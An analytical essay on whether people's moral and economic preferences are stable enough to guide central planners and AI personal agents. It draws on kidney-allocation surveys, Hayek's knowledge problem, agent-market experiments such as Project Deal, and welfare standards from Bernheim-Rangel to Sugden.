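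Hospitals have more patients who need kidneys than kidneys to give them, and some researchers want to use the public's moral judgements to help decide who gets one. These judgements are about what other people should get, unlike preferences about one's own job or timetable. But they still involve tradeoff rates, such as how many extra years of life for one patient would outweigh two more years of waiting by another.

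Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable moral judgements are by asking people to choose between imaginary patients, presented in pairs, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

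One pair of patients in the second study was difficult to choose between. The first patient was of normal weight, would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependants and had been waiting five years, but would be able to work only ten hours a week. The second was overweight, would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had been waiting seven years and would be able to work 30 hours a week. Participants gave the kidney to the first patient 63% of the time. On average, each participant made the choice they personally favoured more often 86% of the time.

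That sounds more consistent than it is. If someone picks the first patient 86% of the time, and her answers are independent, the chance that two of them will differ is

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%

If a hospital asked her once and then again the following week, it would get a different answer almost one time in four. Accidental selections are unlikely to be the reason, because when a message in the second study told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, they did so less than 2% of the time.

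In easy cases, where one patient had the advantage in nearly every respect, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they went against their usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time across both studies, and they were less consistent when they found a case hard or took longer over it. Testing a survey mainly on easy cases would therefore make people's judgements look extremely reliable, even though those cases can be decided without a survey.

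If people's answers change at random, averaging many of them gives a more stable result in hard cases. In another pair from the second study, 53% of answers favoured one patient. If a panel of 82 people as inconsistent as these participants answered that question again, its majority verdict would reverse about one time in five, even if nobody's underlying view had changed. A panel of 8,200 would almost never reverse its verdict. For the pair with a 63% majority, 82 people would be enough for a stable verdict.

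But some of the changes may not be random. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of a larger version of the survey. On average, participants went against their usual choice between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some people seemed to vary at random, while others considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired of answering. If many people simplify in the same way, the average will move too, even in a larger panel.

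Keswani and colleagues also trained simple models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people whose answers and rules were both stable. For the unstable group, the errors also grew over time. A model fitted to answers from one afternoon was becoming out of date within two weeks, but a hospital might use such a model for years.

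## Planners, markets and personal agents

Allocating goods across an economy is harder than allocating kidneys to a hospital's list of patients, because there are millions of goods and everyone wants some of them. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a central planner could know enough to allocate them all. AI has reopened the argument, because machines can now collect and process far more data than any ministry could. How much the extra data helps depends on what kind of knowledge the planner lacks.

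### Hayek's objection and Lange's computer

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices. The board would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over until supply matched demand everywhere.

The most influential reply came from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He granted that economists already knew the condition for an ideal allocation, which is that the tradeoff rate between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. But nobody has all the facts needed to find that allocation, since they keep changing and are scattered among millions of people, such as a haulier who knows which lorries are coming back half empty. Economists call this the *knowledge problem*. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the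 "man on the spot", who could learn what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises, and each household can cut whatever use matters least to it without knowing which power station has failed.

In a 1967 essay, Lange answered that computers had made the objection obsolete, because a planner could now use one to solve the equations for the whole economy "in less than a second". Nobody has tried this on a full economy. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the Soviet authorities turned down a nationwide computer network that Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962 because it would have cost the equivalent of over a trillion dollars today. Chile's smaller attempt ended with the 1973 coup.

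A single market shows what the computer would need. Suppose that at a price of *p* pence, households want to buy 100 − 2*p* units of electricity and power stations will supply 40 + *p*. The two are equal when

100 − 2*p* = 40 + *p*

so the price should be 20p. A board working by trial and error might start at 10p, find that households want 80 units when only 50 are available, and raise the price. At 25p it would find 15 units unsold and lower it again. The computer goes straight to 20p, but only if someone has already entered the 100 and the 2, which describe how much people would buy at prices they may never have faced.

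This difference matters a good deal if people construct their preferences, because Lange sped up his scheme by removing trial and error, the part that coped best with unformed preferences. Under trial and error, people choose at each price and get what they choose, so the board learns demand from the same choices that allocate the goods. Premise 4 does not apply, and it doesn't matter whether a household knew beforehand what it would do at 25p. The computer has to infer what the household would do from earlier data and act on that inference in new circumstances.

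Trial and error is only a partial defence. People face the wrong prices while the board searches for the right ones. If seeing a price changes what people are willing to pay, as it did in several of the market experiments, the price the board settles on may depend on where it started.

### Dispersed, tacit or not yet formed

Writers on the knowledge problem often treat three separate claims as one. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, from Knowledge Problem, describes the missing information as dispersed and tacit, and adds that much of it emerges only through exchange. AI affects each of these three problems differently.

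Knowledge is *dispersed* when somebody has it and the planner does not. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car and whose mechanic uncle would give her a discount. Sarah could easily tell a planner about her uncle, but there are too many people like her to ask. Cheap sensors, phones and language models make asking them much easier.

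Knowledge is *tacit* when somebody has it but can't put it into words. The Cosmos Institute imagines a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she could not list these cues. A model might learn to detect them from recordings. Cars now drive themselves, although Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought that no amount of schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill. The Institute answers that lending depends on social meanings that a driver rarely has to interpret, and that someone must still decide what to record. These are serious difficulties, but they concern how to extract knowledge that the manager already has.

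A preference may also be *not yet formed*. If a woman has no idea how much more rent she would pay for a shorter journey to work, there is no figure for a planner to collect or for a better model to infer. Only this claim depends on preferences being constructed.

Hayek's point that competition creates knowledge is easy to confuse with the claim that it creates preferences. Someone who opens a café on a quiet street finds out whether a café can make money there, which nobody knew before. But the customers may have had settled tastes all along, so the discovery doesn't show that the café gave them new preferences.

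### The case for the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will shift decisions towards the centre. It models a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. Each puts effort into the business and then bargains over the profits. A manager who owns her branch can take it with her if she leaves, which strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more reason to put in effort.

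Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the branches. Let α be the share of the value of her effort that she could still produce without headquarters. When the model divides the profits, her contribution in partnership with headquarters gets a weight of 1/6, and her contribution alone gets a weight of 1/2. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

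λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. If she could produce half of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than two and a half times as productive.

The model represents Hayek's objection as a limit on what headquarters can own. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge that makes the branch profitable, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, so the manager should own them. AI removes this limit by turning her knowledge, such as which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, into data that the company can copy.

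AI also lets headquarters keep track of more branches. In a version of the model with 100 branches and α still at one half, coordination must make effort about 7.6 times as productive if headquarters can handle only 20 branches, but just over 1.5 times as productive if it can handle all 100.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well transfer knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Much of a franchise's tacit skill in marketing and supply is at headquarters, so AI might let a café owner manage without headquarters. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

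Both sides discuss knowledge that somebody already has. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list human preferences among the things that machines may never learn perfectly, but their reason is that some people's tastes are unusual. If a customer hasn't yet formed a view of a new flavour, the branch manager can't know what she thinks of it either, so giving the manager the decision doesn't help. Unformed preferences alone are therefore not an argument for local control.

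Customers need a chance to try a flavour, and a company's headquarters can arrange that. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell shop managers when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. The managers had very little discretion, but customers could still taste a cookie and decide on the spot.

### What the Walkman shows

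The Cosmos Institute uses the Sony Walkman to argue that some preferences do not exist until there is something to buy. In its account, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company, after surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Institute concludes that Sony could never have come up with the Walkman by asking people what they wanted, because their desire for it was "partly a consequence of the product’s existence".

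The story is a good warning against relying on stated preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that there were no preferences to infer. By the Institute's own account, Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. Their behaviour suggested that they would enjoy portable music, even though their survey answers did not. They may have been disposed to like a Walkman long before they saw one, just as someone in 1990 could have been disposed to love touchscreens.

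They are less likely to have had a tradeoff rate, since few people in 1978 could have said how much they would pay for a tape player that could not record. A planner with Morita's observations might have guessed that people would like it, but would probably have needed to put it on sale to find out how much they would pay. Premise 2 again looks more plausible for rates than for likes. The Walkman is famous because it succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often such guesses are right.

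Martinelli thinks planners lack entrepreneurs like Morita. He says an AI system can work out how to reach a goal it is given, but an entrepreneur can choose a new goal and, in pursuing it, uncover and update what consumers want. He also thinks planners must give each person exactly the car, or other good, that they would have bought in a free market, so making 500 cars for a town of 1,000 people isn't enough.

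Evidence that people construct their preferences makes planning harder, and it also undermines the test Martinelli wants to judge it by. If preferences are constructed, the test may not have a single answer. Which car someone would have bought could depend on which others were in the showroom, and on whether she compared them by price or by test drive. A planner who gave her the car she would have bought from one dealer might fail the test if she had visited another.

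### Markets ask questions too

The Cosmos Institute goes further, claiming that taking part in exchange changes people, so the economy a planner wants to model keeps changing. It gives no measurements, but the experiments in which prices shaped people's valuations support a modest version of the claim.

This argument is awkward for a defender of markets. If exchange changes what people want, market prices do not simply reflect the preferences people brought to the market. A market is another elicitation procedure, and premise 3 applies to it too. A planner who asks in some other way may get different answers, but the difference alone doesn't show that the planner's answers are worse.

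Markets still have some advantages. When a customer buys at a posted price, the same choice completes the sale and gives the shop information about what the customer wants. An entrepreneur who misjudges customers loses his own capital, while a planner's mistake can affect a whole country.

People also need to know much less about their own preferences to respond to a posted price than to inform a plan. A woman who can buy an extra degree of warmth for £1 needs to know only whether it is worth more than that to her. Even if she might value it at anything between £2 and £5 when asked, she can decide easily. A planner who wants to compute the whole allocation in advance needs to know how much heating she would buy at every price. Posted prices therefore weaken premise 1, because people can often choose well without knowing their exact tradeoff rates.

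This advantage largely disappears when people bargain, because a negotiator needs a number for the most she should pay or the least she should accept.

### Agents that bargain over noise and buildings

Krier would keep markets and let personal agents do the bargaining. If a child on your street has asthma, the residents' agents would set a price for entering the street, and a delivery lorry's agent would either pay it or take another route. Taxis could pay to cut through a London neighbourhood that now bars cars at certain times. Krier would keep equal votes for questions about a community's values, and leave the state to enforce contracts and prevent dangers that nobody can price, such as the release of a deadly pathogen.

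His plan for new buildings relies most heavily on people's preferences. A developer's agent would have to find a price that every affected homeowner would accept. To stop people holding out for absurd sums, the homeowners could each privately enter the lowest payment they would take, then make a single joint offer. All would receive the same payment, so inflating one's figure would bring no extra money and might prevent the deal.

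This might discourage people from lying, but it does not help people who are unsure. Suppose 20 households would each be better off accepting £10,000, and the developer is willing to pay each of them £12,500. Everyone would gain from the deal. But suppose each household's figure is wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of £3,000. Each then has about an 80% chance of naming a figure below £12,500, and the chance that all 20 do so is

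0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

Somebody would nearly always block, in good faith, a deal that was good for everyone. Adding up the 20 figures and comparing the total with the developer's £250,000 would let most of the errors cancel out. But a household that really needed £15,000 to make up for losing its view could be forced to accept £12,500.

### Moving the problem into the home

Krier expects agents to learn such figures through long conversations, adjustable settings and continuous observation, though never perfectly. The economist Lynne Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin doubt that this gets rid of the knowledge problem. Kiesling summarises their view on her site Knowledge Problem. They think delegation moves the problem into the relationship between a person and her agent. She puts some of what she knows into the settings, and the software infers some more. The rest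 emerges only when she sees what the agent has done and says it isn't what she meant.

The three are partly responding to *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), which argues that agents could greatly reduce the transaction costs of searching, negotiating and eliciting preferences, but leaves the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Knowledge Problem adds that once bargaining costs are low, the main transaction costs will be telling an agent what one wants and checking what it did.

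Kiesling and her colleagues say that people *discover* their preferences by observing outcomes. They therefore accept premise 2, but on their account people could still eventually settle on the right tradeoff rates. In a comment on Knowledge Problem, someone who is evidently one of the three concedes that she overstated the difficulty. People can give an agent rough limits, see what happens and correct it by trial and error.

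This answer works well for charging a car, because the household makes a similar decision every night, soon sees the result, and loses only a few pounds if the agent gets it wrong. It doesn't suit a new building, because a homeowner who discovers what her view was worth only after the tower has gone up can't change the setting and try again.

A writer for Mises Wire, a publication of an institute that campaigns for free markets, objects that two negotiating agents discover nothing beyond what was implicit in the objectives they were given. This overlooks the price, which neither side could have known in advance. But the objection is right about preferences, because if an agent never reports back, its owner has no chance to find out that she gave it the wrong objective.

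### What Project Deal measured

In Project Deal, a small working example of this kind of delegation, AI agents traded the possessions of 69 Anthropic employees after a short interview with each. Anthropic gave everyone a budget of $100 and held four parallel runs of the market. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The 186 deals that people carried out came from one of the all-Opus runs.

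Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Prices in such a market reflect both how well the agents bargain and how much their owners want the goods.

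People did not seem to notice the difference. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of things they had bought and sold, 17 placed the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly fair, people rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06.

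Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it. That concern is reasonable, but the 11 people weren't necessarily mistaken. The runs gave them different goods, and someone might sensibly prefer a bundle with a book she wanted to one that cost a few dollars less.

The experiment does not show whether the agents served their owners well, because people did not trade for themselves in any of the runs. Anthropic also did not test whether the prices people gave in the interview matched what they would have accepted with a buyer in front of them, which is where a preference reversal would show up. The man who ended up with a duplicate of his own snowboard could easily see his agent's mistake, but an owner whose agent paid $40 for a lamp worth $25 to them could not tell from the lamp that the agent had overpaid. The participants were also volunteers who worked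 for the company that made the agents and were spending money it had given them, so other people might be less satisfied with similar results.

### When everyone has an agent

Personal agents can overload a market even if each one serves its owner well. In a simulation for Strange Loop Canon, Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan had customers' agents contact providers of services such as repairs. Once every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests. The share of requests that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and welfare net of search costs fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, because agents could signal how much a customer wanted a provider without messaging everyone.

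The simulation gives each customer six true weights, which add up to 1 and show how much she cares about each feature of a provider. Suppose she gives 0.5 to price, 0.3 to punctuality, 0.2 to style and nothing to the rest. If a provider scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 on those three features, the match is worth

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67

to her, minus the cost of finding him.

Since these weights exist from the start, the 88% loss comes from congestion, not from people being unsure what they want. The recovery is harder to apply to real customers, because their bids are only as reliable as the tradeoff rates behind them. Imas and Krishnan expected an AI's follow-up questions to be very useful, but most of the benefit came from its ability to interpret what customers had already written. This may be partly because the simulated customers already knew what they wanted, whereas a real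 customer might work that out while answering a question.

Agents' mistakes can also distort the prices that are supposed to solve the problem. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of harm. If an agent misunderstands its owner, the owner gets the wrong goods at current prices. If many agents make such mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want, which also affects people whose agents made no mistake. The second harm does not arise if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

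Agents that run on the same model may well share errors, which would not cancel out. For example, if a popular agent overestimated how much its users wanted warm rooms, it would raise the price of electricity on cold evenings, even for households that controlled their heating by hand.

### The limits of a larger search

A great attraction of agents is that they can search far more options than a person can, but a larger search does not make up for an inaccurate picture of the person. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) proves this for a simple model of matching, which could represent dating, hiring or choosing a therapist.

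The model represents each person as a point, with one coordinate for each personality trait. The searcher is at the centre, everyone else is scattered evenly within a distance of 1, and she wants the closest person she can find. When she meets people, she can tell exactly how close they are to her. A platform has only their AI clones, whose coordinates contain random errors, and matches her with the person whose clone is closest to her own.

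If there is only one trait and she meets *m* people, the closest will be at an average distance of 1/(*m* + 1). The platform can search an unlimited number of clones to find a perfect match for hers, but both clones are inaccurate, so the people they represent will still be some distance apart. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, she does better by meeting 17 people herself, however many clones the platform searches. With enough traits, meeting just two people is enough to do better than the platform. In a simulation with larger errors and 10,000 clones, meeting two people gave better results than the platform once there were about 150 traits.

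The result is less damaging to AI than it sounds. With 150 traits, a single random person is at an average distance of 150/151, or 0.993, and the closer of two random people averages 0.990. Meeting two people gives the best result only because every method of searching does almost as badly as picking someone at random.

The errors are also enormous by that point. Each new trait adds an error of the same size, but nobody is ever more than 1 away from the searcher. With 150 traits and the error variance of 0.05 in the simulation, the combined error of two clones is typically

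√(2 × 0.05 × 150) ≈ 3.9

which is nearly four times the greatest possible distance between the searcher and anyone else. It's hardly surprising that the platform struggles. Liang notes that a few core traits might be enough to predict a good match, in which case the result would matter much less. She also shows that making the clones more accurate can keep improving the matches, whereas adding more candidates eventually stops helping.

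Liang assumes that personalities are fixed and that searchers recognise a good match when they meet one, so the limits Liang finds apply even if people don't construct their preferences. If meeting people also changes what a searcher wants, a clone made beforehand would have a further disadvantage.

In the model, if the platform has more accurate clones of one group than of another, it will choose someone from the first group more than half the time, even when the two groups are equally large and equally suitable. Errors scatter the second group's clones more widely, so fewer of them land close to the searcher's. With enough traits, the platform almost always chooses from the first group. An employer that hired this way could reject good applicants simply because they had shared less data.

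### Who holds the right first

Before two agents can bargain over noise, somebody has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. In the standard version of Coase's argument, that decision affects who pays but not whether the noise is made. Suppose an evening of drumming is worth £40 to Finn, and a quiet evening is worth £30 to his neighbour Dora. If Dora has a right to quiet, Finn can pay her £35 to give it up, and he plays. If Finn has a right to play, Dora will offer him at most £30 to stop, so he refuses and plays.

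The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it, can also change the outcome. Suppose Dora would pay at most £20 for a quiet evening if she had no right to one, but would want at least £60 to give it up if she did. Finn values his drumming at £40 in either case.

| Who holds the right | What the other would pay | What the holder would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
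| Dora | Finn: up to £40 | At least £60 | Quiet |
| Finn | Dora: up to £20 | At least £40 | Drumming |

Bargaining has no transaction costs here, and both agents could represent their owners perfectly, but whoever starts with the right keeps it. This is premise 3 on a larger scale. The law determines whether Dora's agent asks her for a buying price or a selling price, and her answer determines whether the street is quiet.

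Krier calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start with existing law and change it through democratic politics. He leaves open whether agents should correct the endowment effect or faithfully represent it.

A faithful agent would report Dora's buying price or her selling price, depending on which the law called for. An agent that corrected the effect would have to replace both with a single value. Finn would get to drum if that value were below £40, and Dora would get her quiet if it were above, so the choice of correction would decide the outcome. List's formula for combining the two prices gives a value of £26, but it assumes that experienced traders are closer to their true valuations.

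Practice might narrow the gap, as it did for List's novice traders, who became much more willing to swap after several months. But Dora would get little practice if an agent did all her trading.

The gap may not be a mistake. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. Similarly, Dora may offer only £20 for quiet because she has only £20 to spare, and may ask for £60 because losing an evening's sleep would hurt her badly. An agent with only the two prices could not distinguish this from a bias. To decide whether to correct her, it would also need information about how a noisy evening affects her and what else she needs the money for.

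## What it means to serve someone whose choices conflict

An agent that gets two different prices from the same person, as Dora's did, needs a standard for deciding which to act on. Suppose Nadia asks an AI agent to rent her a flat. Flat A costs £1,100 a month and is 50 minutes from her office. Flat B costs £1,300 and is 25 minutes away. Flat C costs £1,050 and is 90 minutes away. Nadia works 20 days a month, so living in B instead of A would save her 25 minutes on each of 40 journeys, or 16 hours and 40 minutes a month. The extra £200 in rent comes to £12 for each hour saved.

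The agent asks Nadia for the most extra rent she would pay for B's shorter journey, and says it will treat her answer as a limit. She says £120 a month, or £7.20 per hour of travel saved, so the agent should rent A. But when it shows her the flats side by side, she picks B, and would do so until it cost £250 a month more than A, or £15 an hour. Both answers fit the earlier experiments, in which money counted for more when people named prices and the main attribute counted for more when they chose. If she values every hour of travel equally, both rates put C last, so her price ranks the flats A, B, C and her choice ranks them B, A, C.

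### Ruling out what she never chooses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on whatever is consistent in a person's choices. By their standard, *x* is better than *y* only if the person would never choose *y* when *x* is available, regardless of the other options or the frame. Nadia never takes C when she could have A or B, so the agent can rule out C. She takes A over B in one frame and B over A in the other, so the agent can't rank those two.

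The agent can still put limits on what the shorter journey is worth. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the choice is framed. He concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to her, and does not narrow the range further. By the same reasoning, B's shorter journey is worth between £120 and £250 a month to Nadia. If the agent could bargain B's rent down to £1,210, B would cost only £110 more than A and would be the better choice under either of her answers. The agent can therefore help her by negotiating the rent, without deciding which answer is right.

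The ranking may leave some pairs unranked, but it cannot contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. "A beats B" means that Nadia never chooses B when A is also on offer. If the agent offered her all three flats, she would have to choose one while the flat that beats it was also on offer, which contradicts the definition. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other standard that never overrules a person's choices must leave more pairs unranked.

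Nadia needs somewhere to live, and the standard doesn't settle which flat to rent. Bernheim and Rangel would answer that she has given conflicting guidance, and that accepting this is more honest than inventing a ranking. Each flat is acceptable in the sense that she would choose it in some frame, so an agent that picked one at random would not give her something she always rejects.

An agent that keeps searching has to be more careful. Suppose it rents flat A for Nadia, then moves her to B, which it can't rank against A. A's landlord then advertises it again at £1,110. The agent can't rank A at the new rent against B either, so it moves her back. Nadia pays £10 a month more for the flat she started with. Bernheim and Rangel show that a planner can avoid such losses by moving someone only when the new option is at least as good in every frame.

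A more serious problem is that the agent can rank fewer pairs as it learns more. From Nadia's price alone, it could rank all three pairs of flats. Once it also knows her choice, it can rank only two, A over C and B over C. Suppose she then visits a website that sorts flats by rent, and she favours the cheaper ones, which gives the order C, A, B. She has now chosen C when A and B were both available, so the agent can no longer rank any pair.

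Even a strong tendency will eventually be contradicted if the agent tries enough frames. If someone chooses one flat over another in 90% of frames, and the agent tries frames at random, the chance that they choose that flat every time is 0.9¹⁰ = 35% after ten frames and 12% after 20. An agent that has tried only one frame will therefore have the most complete ranking, but also the least reason to trust it. A slip of the finger could also remove a pair from the ranking, so somebody has to separate accidents from real conflicts before applying the standard.

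### Which answers to throw out

Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might be nearly useless as a guide if every conceivable situation counted. They therefore allow an analyst to discard some situations, as long as she gives a reason.

She must also decide what counts as a frame. If every detail of a situation were part of the option, no one would face the same option twice, and there would be no conflicts to resolve. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the car. The order in which a website lists cars affects only the person choosing, so it belongs to the frame. This test suits personal agents because they choose for someone else. Nadia will have to stand on a crowded train whoever chooses her flat, but the website's sorting order won't affect her once she lives there.

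The best reason to discard a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim proposes calling a choice a mistake when the person misread the options in a way that conflicts with information she had, and would have chosen something else if she had read them correctly.

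Nadia's £120 might fail this test. Suppose the agent told her that B would save 25 minutes each way, but she understood this as 25 minutes a day. She was then offering £120 to save 8 hours and 20 minutes, or £14.40 an hour, close to the £15 implied by her choices. In that case, the agent should discard the £120 and rent B. The agent could resolve the conflict with a short question about what she thought she was paying for.

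Another proposal is to keep the choices that form a consistent pattern and ignore isolated exceptions. But, as Bernheim and Rangel admit, any choice is consistent on its own. Nadia's prices might be consistent with one another, and so might her choices between pairs of flats, which would leave two conflicting patterns and no exception to ignore.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking a person which of her conflicting choices should count only produces one more choice in one more frame. Adding it can't make the ranking more complete unless somebody decides that it outranks her other choices, and that decision would need its own justification. In their example, a person chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment. If she has to say in advance which of those choices should count, she is again choosing in advance, so she can hardly be a neutral judge.

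This is logically right, but it understates how useful asking is. Nadia may not have realised that a limit of £120 would get her flat A. If so, showing her the conflict would correct a misunderstanding, which is a good reason to discard the earlier answer. If she had understood the consequences all along, her new answer would only be a third opinion.

### Choosing as she would without errors

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses Hausman's term "preference purification" for a more ambitious method, which many behavioural economists favour. The economist treats choices that depend on how the options are framed as mistakes, and works out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited brainpower and perfect self-control.

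Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about medical risks contradict one another. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed fitting a psychological model to such answers. Some of its parameters describe what the patient values, and others describe distortions, such as misjudging probabilities or giving losses extra weight. The doctor removes the distortions and chooses according to the values that remain. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's standard, this method always produces a recommendation, which matters when the patient can't be consulted.

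It is sometimes clearly right to correct a person's choice. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs. People often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and it is fair to assume that they would rather pay less, so an agent that switched them to it would be correcting a mistake.

It is much harder to say which of Nadia's answers is the mistake. A designer who thinks people exaggerate the main attribute when they choose will correct her choice and rent A, while one who thinks people exaggerate money when they name prices will correct her price and rent B. Both can cite good experiments. Infante and colleagues make the same point about a study of coffee mugs, in which the typical student valued a mug at $7.12 when selling it and $3.12 when choosing between it and money. The gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12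 too low, though it may look irrational. The choices can't settle this, for much the same reason that behaviour can't separate what people want from how they decide.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that there is always a correct answer to recover. They imagine Joe, who tends to choose whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may still have no way to work out which matters more, and if so, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

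Even if a perfectly rational person would make up his mind and stick to it, SuperReasoner could do so only by picking arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about Joe from his choice. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a chooser with complete and consistent preferences trapped inside a shell of human psychology. They know of no psychological theory that gives us reason to believe such an agent exists.

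Hausman replied that purification needs no such inner chooser. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for her and regrets every binge, we can say that she would do better by her own standards to eat fruit. This is a good answer for her, because nearly everything else she thinks counts against the binge. But Nadia doesn't regret either of her answers. An economist could look for the smallest change that would make her consistent, but she could revise either her price or her choice, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller.

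Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why the method is hard to justify as a way of respecting people's own judgement. If purified preferences are already in Nadia's head, every inconsistent choice she makes goes against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only what she would prefer under ideal conditions, they may not be hers. Thoma points out that someone who knew everything might lose all desire to read, but this is no reason to take away her books now.

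Thoma proposes starting with what people want from the options. Nadia wants free evenings and money in the bank, and these desires are real even if she has no ranking of flats. An economist can then call a choice mistaken if it serves her desires badly. But her desires may be too vague to determine a single ranking, and any method that produces one then adds precision that they lack. Thoma thinks this supports Bernheim and Rangel, whose standard gives no ranking in just those cases. Bernheim now accepts that people construct many of their preferences, and describes "true preferences" as fictions that may help in modelling behaviour.

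The better approach for Nadia therefore depends on whether she could fill the gap in her preferences in only one way or in several. Purification has something to estimate if a week of travelling from each flat would lead her to the same view regardless of which she tried first, but not if she would come to like whichever arrangement she tried first.

### Giving people more to choose from

In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes judging an economy by what people can choose, without asking which option is better for them. He starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value even if people's preferences are incoherent. Under this standard, Nadia's opportunities matter, whatever she turns out to want.

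More options for one person can mean fewer for another, so Sugden needs a standard of opportunity that works for everyone at once. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) requires that people's choices fit together, so that people buy only what others are selling. It also requires that if the rules prevent a feasible combination of trades, at least one person has no reason to want her part in it, because she could get the same goods without it and keep more money.

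A market with a single price for each good passes this test. Suppose lamps sell for £20. The rules prevent Finn from buying Dora's lamp for £25 or £15, but he would refuse to pay £25 because he can get the same lamp for £20, and she would refuse £15 because she can sell hers for £20. Every trade the rules exclude is one that somebody would sensibly refuse. The argument assumes that people prefer more money to less, but their choices can otherwise depend on the frame to any degree. Such a market also requires little inference, because whoever sets the prices needs to predict only total supply and demand, not each person's choices.

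A system that assigns people flats falls far short of Sugden's standard because it gives each person only one option. A stronger version of the standard, which applies the same test to every group and every individual, requires that everyone at least be able to keep what they started with. A planner who moved Nadia out of a flat she owned because a model predicted she would be happier elsewhere would break this rule, even if the prediction was right.

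A personal agent can do much better. Nadia could already rent a flat by herself, and letting the agent rent one for her is an added option as long as she can still see the full list, overrule the agent and dismiss it. If the agent hid flat C because she never picks it, she would have no complaint under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, but under Sugden's she would have lost an opportunity. She would lose more if landlords stopped dealing with anyone who didn't have an agent.

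However, the agent still has to pick a flat, and Sugden's standard applies only to menus. It leaves most menus unranked because, as Thoma notes, it ranks one above another only when the first contains everything in the second and something more. If one website offers A and B and another offers A and a houseboat, the standard ranks neither above the other. It also doesn't address distribution, and Nadia's freedom to rent any flat in London is worth little if she can't afford one.

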